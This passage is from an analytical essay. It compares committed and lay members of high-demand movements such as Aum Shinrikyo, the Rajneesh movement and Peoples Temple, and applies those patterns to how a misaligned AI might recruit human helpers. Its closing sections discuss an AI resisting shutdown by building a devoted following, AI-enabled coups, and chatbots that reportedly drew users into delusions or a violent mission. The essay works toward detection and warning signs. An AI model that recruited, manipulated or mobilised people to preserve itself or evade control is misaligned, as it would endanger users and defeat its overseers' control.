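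Members can also leave after decades in a group. Six of the seven former Cooneyites in Parr and Wilson's study had discovered that the sect's preachers were hiding its origins. The preachers claimed an unbroken line back to Christ's disciples, but William Irvine, a Scottish lay preacher, had founded the sect in Ireland in about 1897. Nobody in the sect would discuss their doubts with them, and they left, although it meant cutting ties with family and friends. The study covers only seven people who left, so it cannot be used to estimate how many of the sect's roughly 4,000 members in New Zealand learned the same facts and stayed.

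## Why full-time members accept more risk and obey more

While they serve, full-time members usually give up more than lay followers and follow harder orders, though they may leave sooner. In the Rajneesh movement, Aum Shinrikyo and Peoples Temple, nearly all the people who killed or tried to kill outsiders were full-time members, but most full-time members of these movements never took part in a violent crime.

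| Movement | Full-time core | Operational circle | Gravest harm | What other members knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientology | about 5,000 in 2014 | size unknown; senior officials of the Guardian's Office | infiltrating government offices and copying files | unclear |
| Unification Church | about 2,000 in the United States in the early 1980s | four people convicted in Korea in 2026 | bribes and illegal political funds | probably nothing |
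| Rajneesh movement | 2,000 to 2,500 in Oregon | about a dozen for the poisonings, nine in the murder plot | poisoning 751 people; plotting to kill a prosecutor | most said they learned the extent of it only after Sheela fled |
| Aum Shinrikyo | about 1,100 in 1995 | five on the subway, twelve disciples sentenced to death | repeated murders and two sarin attacks | many hints about sarin, little about the murders |
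| Peoples Temple | about 950 in Jonestown | about a dozen gunmen | killing Ryan and four others; murdering 270 to 300 children | everyone in the pavilion saw the deaths |
| Hare Krishna | no reliable total | none known | abuse of children in boarding schools | unclear |

The figures come from different years, so they are only a rough guide. Scientology's offenders belonged to an agency separate from the Sea Org, its best-known core. In the Hare Krishna schools, many people faced allegations of abuse, but there is no sign that a secret group planned it. Jonestown is the only case in which a leader ordered the whole core to do something lethal. In the other cases, the small numbers count only the people the leaders used, so we can't tell from them how many would have agreed.

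Full-time members might obey more because demanding groups attract and keep unusually willing people, because membership changes people, or because members who live in the group risk losing their home and income if they refuse. All three explanations can be partly true, but they predict different outcomes when a member moves out and finds a job. If he was unusually willing from the start, he should stay that way. If membership made him willing, his willingness should fade slowly. If he obeyed because he depended on the group, his obedience should drop as soon as he has his own home and income.

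### Costly rules and the people who accept them

Some groups impose rules that seem to benefit nobody, such as shaved heads, odd clothes or bans on ordinary pleasures. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) explained such rules economically by treating a religion as a club whose members produce its benefits together, so each member gains more when the others take part fully. Such a club attracts free riders, people who enjoy the singing, the friendship and the help in hard times but contribute little. In 1994 he used the same argument to explain why strict churches are often stronger than lenient ones.

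Suppose half-hearted members gain 2 units of benefit from belonging to a group and committed members gain 5. The leaders then impose a rule that lowers every member's benefit by 3 units. Half-hearted members would now lose 1 unit by staying, so they leave, while committed members would still gain 2, so they stay.

At this point the rule has made the committed members worse off, since they used to gain 5. They benefit only if the group gets much better once the half-hearted have gone. If everyone who remains works harder, a committed member's gain might rise to 9, or 6 after subtracting the rule's burden of 3. The rule also has to stop half-hearted people from coming back to the improved group. If they would gain 2.5 from it, they stay out when the burden is 3 but not when it is 2.

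Berman and Laitin (2008), in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods*, set out the model more formally. Each member divides a fixed number of hours, T, between paid work, H, and religious activity, R, so that T = H + R. Work pays an hourly wage, w, so H hours buy wH/p units of ordinary goods at price p. Members also benefit from a shared good, such as mutual insurance, whose quality depends on the average R in the group. An extra hour of R helps everybody, but each member counts only the benefit to himself, so members choose less R than would be best for them all. A ban on outside pleasures works like a tax on wages because it leaves members less to spend their money on, which makes paid work less attractive.

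A sacrifice that destroys something of value does not tax anything, so Berman and Laitin explain it differently, as a signal. People with high wages give fewer hours to the group because their time is worth more elsewhere. If joining requires a large enough sacrifice, they stay away, and those who join have shown that they expect to take part a great deal. The best sacrifice for the group is the smallest one that keeps high-wage people out, about 2.5 units in the example above.

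As Iannaccone and Berman point out in *Religious extremism*, this model predicts that strict groups will appeal most to people with poor prospects outside. The evidence from the six movements is mixed. Galanter found that people who joined the Unification Church had weaker outside ties than those who dropped out late, which fits the prediction. But Rajneesh's followers in Oregon were mostly graduates, and many had given up good careers. Some of them had been lonely and anxious, so their old lives may have been worth less to them than their salaries suggest. However, an economist could explain almost any recruit this way, and the prediction would then rule out very little.

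Outside money can lead a group to demand more of its members. Iannaccone and Berman describe Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who received increasingly generous support from the government and from Jews abroad over three decades. The men extended their full-time religious study by about a decade. Iannaccone and Berman argue that a subsidy attracts less committed people, so the group has to ask for more sacrifice to keep them out. A leader with rich donors may therefore demand more from his full-time members even though he needs their labour less.

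Laboratory experiments suggest that requiring a sacrifice can affect who joins a group, even when the group isn't religious. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues gave people money to divide between a private account and a group account, where contributions grew and benefited everyone in the group. Participants could choose their group, and in "high sacrifice" groups each dollar kept in the private account was worth less. People who wanted to free-ride tended to avoid those groups, and those who joined contributed more.

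Willingness to make sacrifices does not always predict how someone will behave later. LEVYNA, a Czech laboratory that runs experiments on religion, reports three studies with more than 2,200 participants. When people had to decide quickly, costly signals separated cooperative people from selfish ones more clearly, but did not consistently predict who would cooperate afterwards. When people had time to think, low-cost signals were the better guide. If a recruit shaves his head after one exciting weekend, that may therefore be a poor indication of his later commitment.

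Historical communes offer a test over longer periods. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected the rules and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members. Religious communes with more demanding rules lasted longer, but secular ones did not. The economic model does not easily explain this difference, because a ban on meat or alcohol should deter half-hearted people from a secular commune just as well. Perhaps believers keep following such rules because they expect a reward in the next life, while members of secular communes soon question the rules' purpose.

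Religion itself may not help communes survive. Among 143 American communes from 1776 to 1900, 63% of the religious ones survived for ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. But *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) examined 454 modern communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival between 1995 and 2000, after accounting for other differences between them. Communes did better if they were larger, older or owned their land. The analysis also included joining fees and income sharing, but the paper does not report either as important.

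Five years is a short period, and Bader and colleagues relied on a directory that lists only nonviolent groups that let their members leave, which would have excluded Aum and perhaps Jonestown. All these studies also measure how long a commune survives, and a commune can survive for a century without asking anyone to take a serious risk. The studies support the idea that rules that demand sacrifice help groups keep committed people, but they don't show what those people would do if a leader ordered a crime.

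### How membership changes people

The sociologist Rosabeth Kanter compared 30 American communes of the nineteenth century, nine of which lasted at least 25 years. Those nine made more use of practices that she thought built commitment. Members gave up pleasures and invested their property, which gave them a stake in staying. They renounced outside relationships and worked and ate together, which tied them to each other. Practices such as public confession, along with a sense of higher purpose, led them to judge themselves by the group's standards.

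Kanter's critics object that lasting 25 years is a crude measure of success, because people join communes for many reasons. It is also hard to tell from her evidence whether demanding communes made their members more committed or attracted people who already were. Having to hand over one's savings makes it harder to leave, and puts off anyone who is not serious. Both effects would make the demanding communes last longer.

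David Bromley and Anson Shupe, who had studied the Unification Church, argued that many recruits start by playing a role. They live in the centre, sell flowers and talk like the other members, and if they come to believe, it is while doing these things. Bromley and Shupe were questioning the usual assumption that people believe first and obey later. In Lofland and Stark's model, for example, a recruit accepts the doctrine before intensive contact turns him into a deployable agent.

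On this view, a member's hard work is weak evidence of conviction. Most of the former Unification Church members Beckford interviewed had hidden their doubts for a long time and kept working until they suddenly left. People can also stop obeying while they still believe. Many who left the Hare Krishna temples kept their faith in Krishna but stopped taking orders from the temple presidents.

William Swann, Ángel Gómez and other psychologists have studied a stronger kind of attachment, identity fusion, in which a person feels at one with a group. In a common test, people see pictures of a small circle representing themselves and a large one representing the group, and choose the picture that best shows the relationship. Those who choose the small circle completely inside the large one count as fused. In experiments in Spain, fused people were more likely than others to say they would throw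 themselves in front of a runaway trolley to save fellow Spaniards.

A 2023 meta-analysis of many such studies, by Anna Varmann, Jonas Kunst and colleagues, found that people who were more fused with a group were also more inclined towards extreme action on its behalf. However, most of the studies relied on what people said they would be willing to do. It is easy to say on a questionnaire that you would die for your country, and few people who say so will ever face the choice.

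In 2011, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 179 Libyan revolutionaries. Front-line fighters were more likely than those in support roles to feel closer to their battalion than to their families. This is better evidence than answers to hypothetical trolley problems, because the fighters had risked their lives. But combat may have created the bond, in which case the bond does not explain why they went to the front.

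Fusion explains risk tolerance better than obedience because it ties a member to the group, and a leader's order may threaten the group. A strongly attached member might accept great danger to protect the others and still refuse an order to kill them. Christine Miller, who argued with Jim Jones in the Jonestown pavilion that the babies deserved to live, may have cared about the people there as much as anyone who drank the poison.

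### Dependence and the cost of leaving

The term "greedy institution", which Hall applied to Peoples Temple, comes from the sociologist Lewis Coser. Such an institution relies mainly on weakening its members' ties to anyone else with a claim on them, so it does not need walls as a prison does. One of Coser's examples was rulers who gave important posts to eunuchs and foreigners. These officials had no family or local allies to support them, so they depended completely on the ruler's favour.

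Several of the six movements kept members from raising their own children. The Sea Org does not let its members have children, while Hare Krishna and Unification Church leaders had other people look after members' children. These arrangements could work without making anyone more devout, because they left no children at home who might have asked a parent to stay.

Rochford found that Hare Krishna parents kept their vows but gave less time to the temple, which supports this explanation. If parenthood had weakened their faith, they should have become less strict about their vows too.

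Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who studied communes, emphasized what members lose by leaving. According to Bader and colleagues, he found that communes with strict admission standards tended to be harder to leave and less likely to fail. He also found that the strongest predictor of whether somebody would leave was how much love they received from other members. A popular member has more to lose by leaving, even if she has a flat and a job to go to. Pitchford and colleagues list new or repaired relationships outside the group among the reasons for leaving, along with a rise in wealth or status that the group's religion does not accommodate.

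A simple calculation shows how exit costs could affect obedience. Suppose that a member who refuses an order has to leave. She will obey as long as the order costs her no more than she would lose by leaving, so the costliest order she will accept is

gain from membership + exit cost.

A lay follower and a full-time member might each be 5 units better off in the group than outside it. If the lay follower would lose 1 more unit by leaving, he will obey orders that make him up to 6 units worse off. If the full-time member would lose 10 more, because she would also lose her home and all her friends, she will obey orders that make her up to 15 units worse off. A leader can therefore demand two and a half times as much from her, even though she is no more devoted than he is.

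For most people, the guilt and risk of prison from obeying an order to kill somebody would far exceed 15 units, so a leader could completely control their working hours and still be unable to make them kill. The calculation also leaves out many options between obeying and leaving. The Sea Org can send a disobedient member to the Rehabilitation Project Force, and the man who sneaked snacks to Veena in Oregon seems to have gone unpunished.

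Committing a crime for a group makes leaving it riskier. Someone who has helped with a murder risks prison if he goes to the police, and his accomplices have a reason to stop him, as happened with Taguchi in Aum. A first crime may therefore make later ones easier to order. Prosecutors can reduce the risk by offering leniency, as they did to the conspirators who testified about the plot against Charles Turner.

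The best evidence that circumstances matter is the contrast between Jonestown and San Francisco on the last day of Peoples Temple. Differences in commitment alone can hardly explain it.

### Can brainwashing keep members in?

Critics of high-demand groups once used "brainwashing" mainly to explain why people joined. Barker tested this idea in the Unification Church. She found that about 90% of workshop guests had no further involvement, whereas most should have joined if the workshops could overpower anyone who attended. Since the guests had all heard the same lectures, much of the difference between those who joined and those who didn't must have come from the guests themselves. Barker accepted that members tried hard to influence guests, but she considered influence normal and objected that "brainwashing" implies the person could not have chosen otherwise.

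Zablocki and Stephen Kent defended a narrower claim, that brainwashing is useful for keeping members but not for obtaining them. Zablocki quoted Kent's view in a 1998 article on exit costs. By "brainwashing," Zablocki meant a process by which a charismatic group turns an isolated person into a deployable agent. The fact that most workshop guests go home does not refute this claim, since guests have not been through the process. Even a high dropout rate among new members would be compatible with it if the group used these methods on only a few people.

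Departures by established members are more of a problem for the claim. The Headleys left the Sea Org after well over a decade, most of Aum's members left after the police raids, and even Ikuo Hayashi, one of the subway attackers, soon confessed. If years of pressure had permanently changed how these people made decisions, one would expect the effects to last longer after the pressure stopped.

Zablocki could reply that brainwashing makes leaving psychologically harder, for example through a fear of hell, without making it impossible. That is reasonable, but brainwashing is then difficult to tell from other obstacles to leaving. A renunciate may stay because Aum has changed his thinking, because he has always believed in karma, or because he is 55 and has never had an ordinary job. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to follow people from before they joined and compare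 those who would lose equally little by leaving, which no study of the six movements does.

People on both sides have been selective with evidence. In a 1995 address to other scholars of religion, Barker admitted that some of them had reacted to hostile accounts by being unbalanced themselves. They had sometimes withheld damaging information about movements for fear that others would use it to justify deprogramming. Some critics have been equally reluctant to mention anything good about the groups. The narrow claim may well be true of some people whom a group confined and forced to confess, such as those Kent describes in the Rehabilitation Project Force. For most full-time members, the prospect of losing home, friends and income is enough to explain why they did not leave sooner.

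### Defection in militant groups

Leaders planning a secret attack have a particular reason to worry about people leaving, because a single defector can expose everyone involved. Berman and Laitin argue that this is the main difficulty in organising suicide attacks. An attack needs only a few volunteers, who may be easier to find than most people assume. Finding accomplices who will not betray the plan is much harder.

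Berman and Laitin think demanding religious groups can be unusually lethal for the same reasons that they can be unusually good at running schools and clinics. Members have made sacrifices that half-hearted people would avoid, and their families depend on the group's services. A man who betrays the group may therefore lose his children's school and his parents' medical care.

To test this, Berman and Laitin compared militant groups in Israel, the Palestinian territories and Lebanon. Hamas and Hezbollah, which provide many social services, carried out deadlier suicide attacks than Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which has similar beliefs about armed struggle but provides few services. This counts against the idea that theology alone makes a group dangerous. However, three organisations are too few to settle the question, and they differ in other ways that might affect their attacks.

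Most supporters of these groups live at home, and many have ordinary jobs. If Berman and Laitin are right, a group can make people reliable without housing them in a commune, as long as it provides something their families cannot easily replace. Lay followers might then be as hard to turn against the group as full-time members. In most of the six movements, however, lay followers depended on the group much less than these families do.

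The theory also helps explain why the secret circles in Oregon and Japan broke down so quickly. Services and friendships can discourage betrayal only while the group can still provide them. By the time most of Sheela's accomplices had to decide whether to talk, she had fled and the commune was closing. In Aum's case, the leaders were already in custody. Staying loyal to the group no longer protected members, so they had more reason to seek protection by cooperating with prosecutors.

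### Why most full-time members did not commit serious crimes

Strict groups are not usually violent. Berman and Laitin note that most religious radicals, meaning members of groups that keep apart from mainstream culture, are nonviolent and apolitical. Iannaccone and Berman write that a group's militancy can change dramatically while its strictness stays about the same. For example, the Palestinian branch of the Muslim Brotherhood, from which Hamas developed, opposed violence against Israel for decades, although its members made demanding religious commitments throughout this period and afterward. It changed course only during the first Palestinian uprising, when secular nationalists threatened to take its supporters.

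Theology often changes after policy does. Iannaccone and Berman observe that such groups are very good at reinterpreting their sacred texts to justify a new course. Asahara seems to have done this with *poa* after Taguchi's murder, so outsiders could not have relied on Aum's earlier teachings to reveal a plan to kill.

Personality does not reliably predict who will carry out an attack either. Berman and Laitin cite the psychologist Ariel Merari, who interviewed Palestinians whose suicide attacks had failed, as well as attackers' families. He found that the attackers were psychologically healthy, and none of his interviewees gave religion or rewards in the afterlife as the main motive. His interviewees were people willing to talk, and the attackers may not have fully understood their own motives. Still, a leader looking for accomplices could not have found them simply by choosing the most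 pious or the most disturbed followers.

In Aum, the twelve disciples sentenced to death equalled about 1.1% of the renunciates, who lived in communes. If all twelve were renunciates, then renunciates were much more likely than lay believers to be among these killers, but about 99 in 100 renunciates were not.

Asahara asked so few people that the 1.1% doesn't show how many would have been willing. A renunciate who worked in Aum's kitchens might have refused to release sarin, or been as elated as Nakagawa was when Asahara chose him. Asahara had little reason to find out, since anyone he asked might have gone to the police.

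Jones gave everyone in Jonestown a lethal order, but because guards were present, it is hard to tell how many people obeyed willingly. He sent only about a dozen men to the airstrip, and nobody knows what share of the other residents would have agreed to go.

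## What the two layers imply for an AI seeking human helpers

A misaligned AI running in a data centre could write software and send messages, but it would still need people for most physical work. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a rogue AI "would depend on human industrial infrastructure for energy and hardware". It might get help through persuasion, blackmail or money, or by offering a dictator technological or political advantages. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says this dependence would end when AI systems run the mines, factories and power plants so completely that they "don't need any cognitive or physical inputs from human labor".

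Some writers think an AI could win people over quickly. The Spectator discusses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. It also describes a 2002 experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out. At least two gatekeepers did, although he had nothing of value to offer them. This suggests that a persuasive person can sometimes get one person to do one thing. But the gatekeepers were playing a game, so they risked nothing by giving in, and nobody needed their help afterwards.

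One gatekeeper may be enough to free an AI, but *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay on an AI safety forum, rejects the idea that a handful of devoted helpers would be enough to protect it and act for it. The essay imagines an AI that depends on one large data centre and wants to avoid being shut down. Winning over a few of the company's staff "might fracture the organization" unless all the important people were won over at about the same time. Even then, legislators, the public or another country could shut the AI down. The AI in the essay therefore seeks a mass following, so that switching it off would be unpopular.

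The essay assumes that 25% to 30% of the public can readily take up fanatical beliefs, but supports this only with a general appeal to history and calls the whole scenario very uncertain. It still raises the useful question of whether an AI might need a few people who would do almost anything for it or a great many who would do a little. The six movements suggest that recruiting the first group is quite different from recruiting the second.

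### Secret circles and the groups behind them

Small groups have done great harm. Five people released the sarin on the Tokyo subway, and about a dozen were behind the salad bar poisonings in Oregon. But they came from full-time cores of roughly 1,000 to 2,500 people, and many had lived and worked near their leaders for years. Asahara and Sheela could watch how people responded to hard orders before asking anyone to commit a crime. An AI would know a user mainly from what the user typed, which might be a lot but would be hard to verify.

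Aum also needed many more people to make its weapons than to use them. An AI might supply technical knowledge, but people would still have to rent the building and do the work. The number of people at the scene of an attack therefore understates how many helpers the attack required.

Members eventually exposed both circles, but too late to prevent the attacks. The Oregon poisoners kept their secret for about a year, and Aum's killers kept theirs for about six. So an AI that needed secrecy for a few months might well get it. An AI that depended on people for ten years would have to keep them loyal through marriages, illnesses, police interviews and doubts.

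### How many people it would have to reach

Barker's London figures imply at least 25 workshop guests for every Unification Church member who was still there two years later. The number of guests needed to produce one ten-year member depends on how people leave. If one guest in ten joins, it takes about 55 guests with the hypothetical mix of quick and slow leavers used earlier to illustrate tenure, and about 1,000 if all members leave at the same rate. The Family had about one adult member left for every 19 people who had joined, which would mean about 190 guests per remaining member at the same one-in-ten joining rate.

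A reasonable range is therefore 25 to 1,000 guests. These guests had already accepted an invitation, so recruiters must have approached many more people who said no.

If a secret circle is about 1% of the core, a group would need about 1,200 lasting members, drawn from at least 30,000 workshop guests, to produce a dozen conspirators. These figures probably overstate how many people a leader would need, since the leaders never asked most of their members to commit a crime.

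These ratios may not apply to chatbots. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in 2025, and if only one in a million became devoted to it, that would be 800 people, close to Aum's 1,100 renunciates. A chatbot also needs no recruiters to cook for guests or sit up talking with them. But a workshop guest had given up a couple of days to hear about a new life, whereas a chatbot user may only want help with a letter. The church could then offer the guest a bed, work, friends and eventually a spouse. A chatbot can't offer most of these, so its users usually have less to lose by leaving.

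People would also have to be talking to that particular AI. A misaligned system deployed as a popular assistant would have millions of users, but the company running it could examine their conversations. A system that had escaped from its developer might avoid this scrutiny but would have to find an audience from scratch.

### People who give a little

The best experimental evidence concerns the kind of help lay followers give, such as donations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with experienced human persuaders in text conversations. In one experiment, participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for over seven years. Compared with people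 who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more.

About four and a half months later, when participants faced a new decision about donating, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. In their experiments on political opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 over five to ten months. They traced its advantage to the amount of information it could deliver. When they limited the AI to the message length and typing speed of expert debaters, it did no better than the debaters.

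A donor who gives away part of a small bonus risks almost nothing and has no further obligation. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether an AI could get somebody to hide equipment or lie to the police. It is more relevant to the mass following in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, where the fading is a problem only if the AI talks to each person once.

Many people now talk to the same chatbot every day, and some object strongly when it changes. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth, with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash was severe enough for OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back temporarily for paying users. OpenAI later announced that it would end developers' access to the model in February 2026.

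Only part of the protest over GPT-4o came from devotion. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 402 of 1,482 posts (27%) expressed a personal attachment to the model, such as companionship. Many other users objected for practical reasons, such as having built their work around its habits. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger set of posts and classifies 6,262 of them, about 11%, as collective action. Posting, complaining and threatening to cancel are lay activities that people can do from home, and together they were enough to make a large company partly reverse a decision, at least for a while.

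*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model built for emotional attunement could lead users to oppose its retirement, and who saw the attachment itself as a safety concern. The worry is fair, but people can campaign for a model that has no aims of its own, just as they campaign to save a television series. The protest shows that users can organise against a model's retirement. It is much weaker evidence that a scheming AI could direct them or that they would break the law.

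### Users who go further

A smaller number of people give chatbots a large part of their lives. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. She found that from about April 2025, some users announced that their chatbot, most often GPT-4o, had "awakened" as a distinct persona. They posted less about their earlier interests and let the persona write most of their posts. They also set up forums and websites for it and campaigned for AI rights. Some helped it continue on another company's model. Many personas shared a mystical vocabulary about spirals, which outsiders call Spiralism.

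These users fall between lay followers and a full-time core. They give many hours and take on goals connected with the persona, but keep their own homes and incomes. Posts written almost entirely by the persona seem to have peaked in June and July 2025, only two or three months after the awakenings began. That would be a short tenure even by the standards of the Unification Church. But Lopez relied on public posts and gives no count of people, so she can't show how many carried on in private. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, notes that her comparison with parasites has been mostly descriptive and asks what it would predict.

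Some people also obey an AI in private conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Some users called it "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for basic decisions and wrote things like "I submit". In some cases they also submitted to it on matters of money and physical safety. Such behaviour was rare. Even the most common severe problem they measured, replies from Claude that could seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations.

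Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, and found them in 0.018% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the round number they use for a large chatbot, that would be 18,000 a day. But their examples are mostly things like sending a romantic message that Claude had written and regretting it, which is much less serious than joining a conspiracy. The count may be too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Some users who write "Master" may be playing a game that they would drop if it required any sacrifice.

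The clearest case of someone taking a serious risk for an AI is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida. Most of what is public about the case comes from his family's lawsuit against Google, and the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit alleges Google chatbot was behind a user's delusions and death* (2026) summarises their claims. Gavalas began using Google's chatbot, Gemini, in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans. It came to write to him as a romantic partner and led him to believe that he had been chosen to free it from captivity. In September he went to an area near Miami airport with knives and tactical gear, expecting to intercept a truck and destroy it along with any witnesses. The truck did not exist, and he never attacked anyone. He killed himself on 2 October.

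Google responded that Gemini had told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. No court has established the family's account, but if it is broadly right, he went from ordinary use to an armed mission within about two months, with no commune, teacher or other believer present. By comparison, one of Lofland and Stark's converts took 11 months just to move into the group's house. His case would count against the idea that extreme service always needs years of in-person training.

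The Gavalas case does not show that the AI gained a useful helper. Gemini sent Gavalas to meet a truck that wasn't there, which looks more like a chatbot continuing a story than a system pursuing a plan. He was also extremely unwell, and an AI that wanted someone to look after equipment for a year would need a much more stable person.

Other cases raise the same doubt. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who had been harmed by using chatbots, according to them or their relatives. One user, who died by suicide, believed that the AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and therefore felt obliged to kill its employees. Another tried to found a church and wrote at length as its prophet. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Because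 the study selected people who had reportedly been harmed, its percentages do not apply to users in general.

Not all violence linked to a chatbot is committed on its behalf. In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had a history of mental instability, killed his mother and himself. NDTV's *Google Gemini 'Coached' Florida Man Into Suicide* reports that ChatGPT had reinforced his belief that she might be spying on him and planning to poison him. He seems to have acted out of fear of her, whereas Gavalas allegedly set out to free his chatbot. Only the Gavalas case resembles a follower taking risks for a leader, and there is no sign that the chatbot had a plan.

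### Helpers who need no devotion

Many tasks don't require a believer. In early 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hire people for physical jobs. The Decoder thought it was probably a joke, and one of the site's first listings offered $100 to anyone who would hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid them to. Gizmodo concluded that the founder was serious but advised caution about the site's claim of 70,000 sign-ups. By April, Daily Friend (2026) was reporting more than 700,000. Signing up takes almost no effort, so the number of people who have done a job for an AI is probably far smaller.

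In February, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked what would happen once AI agents started to offer humans paid bounties for tasks (*Import AI 443*). The answer depends on the task. A courier can carry a parcel without knowing what is in it, and Aum's lay believers helped to pay for weapons that most of them knew nothing about. Here an unwitting helper is more useful than a devoted one, because he has no secret to reveal. But a paid stranger has little reason to stay once the work looks criminal, and may well go to the police. Devotion matters most for jobs that are visibly illegal, last a long time, or require trusted access to a particular place.

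Software could also do much of the work for which leaders once needed a full-time core. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. They worry particularly about company leaders who replace employees with "singularly loyal AI systems". A chief executive could have those systems make the next generation secretly loyal too, without any other human knowing. They focus on human leaders, but the argument also applies to a misaligned AI. If its copies can do the planning, bookkeeping and programming, it needs to recruit fewer people, and fewer might betray it.

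This is a strong objection to using the six movements as a guide, because most of a movement's full-time members did ordinary work such as cooking, selling and filing. It is weaker for physical tasks, at least until AI systems reach the self-sufficiency that Cotra describes. It also holds only if the copies stay loyal, which is itself an alignment question.

An AI could also talk to every follower for hours each day, remember what each of them had said, and adjust its replies. Rajneesh spoke only to a few staff during his first years in Oregon. Jones could address everyone in Jonestown at once, but he could not have spent hours a day alone with each of more than 900 people. Lofland and Stark thought daily contact with total converts turned believers into deployable agents, and a chatbot can at least provide the daily contact.

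It is uncertain whether an AI could hold people as strongly as a group does. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) suggests that chatbots could split communities into many "dyadic bubbles", each containing one person and one AI with their own standards for what is true. A person in such a bubble hears no dissent and has no fellow members who could betray him, but he also has none to impress, no friends to lose by quitting and no guards to stop him leaving. The pressure that held people in Jonestown came largely from the others in the pavilion. An AI's constant attention could replace some of this pressure, and much of it for a lonely person, but no study has yet followed such users for years.

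A chatbot's hold on its users also depends on its developer. OpenAI could change GPT-4o with an update or withdraw it, which nobody could do to Asahara while he was free. Some of the users Lopez describes got around this by moving their persona to another model, so the developer's control isn't complete.

### Warning signs

Sharma and colleagues found that users who treated Claude as an authority, or were strongly attached to it, were more likely to show signs of having acted on distorted beliefs or advice. Their other two risk factors, dependence and personal vulnerability, showed the same pattern. No single factor would work well as a warning sign. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, which would be roughly 300,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations, and nearly all of the people in them pose no danger to anyone. Users also tended to rate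 the worrying conversations more highly than others, so a company that relied on satisfaction scores would miss the problem.

The six movements suggest looking for changes that occur together. One is a change of purpose, when someone who came for help with his own problems starts working mainly for the AI's supposed interests. Wallis saw this in Scientology, and Lopez describes something similar on Reddit. Another is a break with people outside. The Gavalas lawsuit alleges that Gemini called Gavalas's father a foreign intelligence asset, which would have discredited one of the people best placed to help his son. A request to act secretly offline is more serious than any number of affectionate messages, especially if the act is illegal, because a first crime makes it harder to back out.

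A group's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. ISKCON was much larger than Sheela's circle, and as far as anyone knows it never had a secret unit for killing outsiders. A few people who control money and keep secrets from the other followers would be more worrying than a large, noisy campaign to save an AI model.

Timing may be a better clue, because Sheela and Jones both acted when they thought outsiders were about to destroy what they had built. Sheela's circle began planning to kill Charles Turner after a fraud investigation and a costly verdict, and Jones's gunmen attacked as members were leaving with a congressman. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is an announcement that its developer will retire or retrain it. Most people who object will only be sad or annoyed, but a user who believes the developer is about to kill someone he loves may feel entitled to do things he would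 otherwise never consider, whether or not the AI has asked him to.
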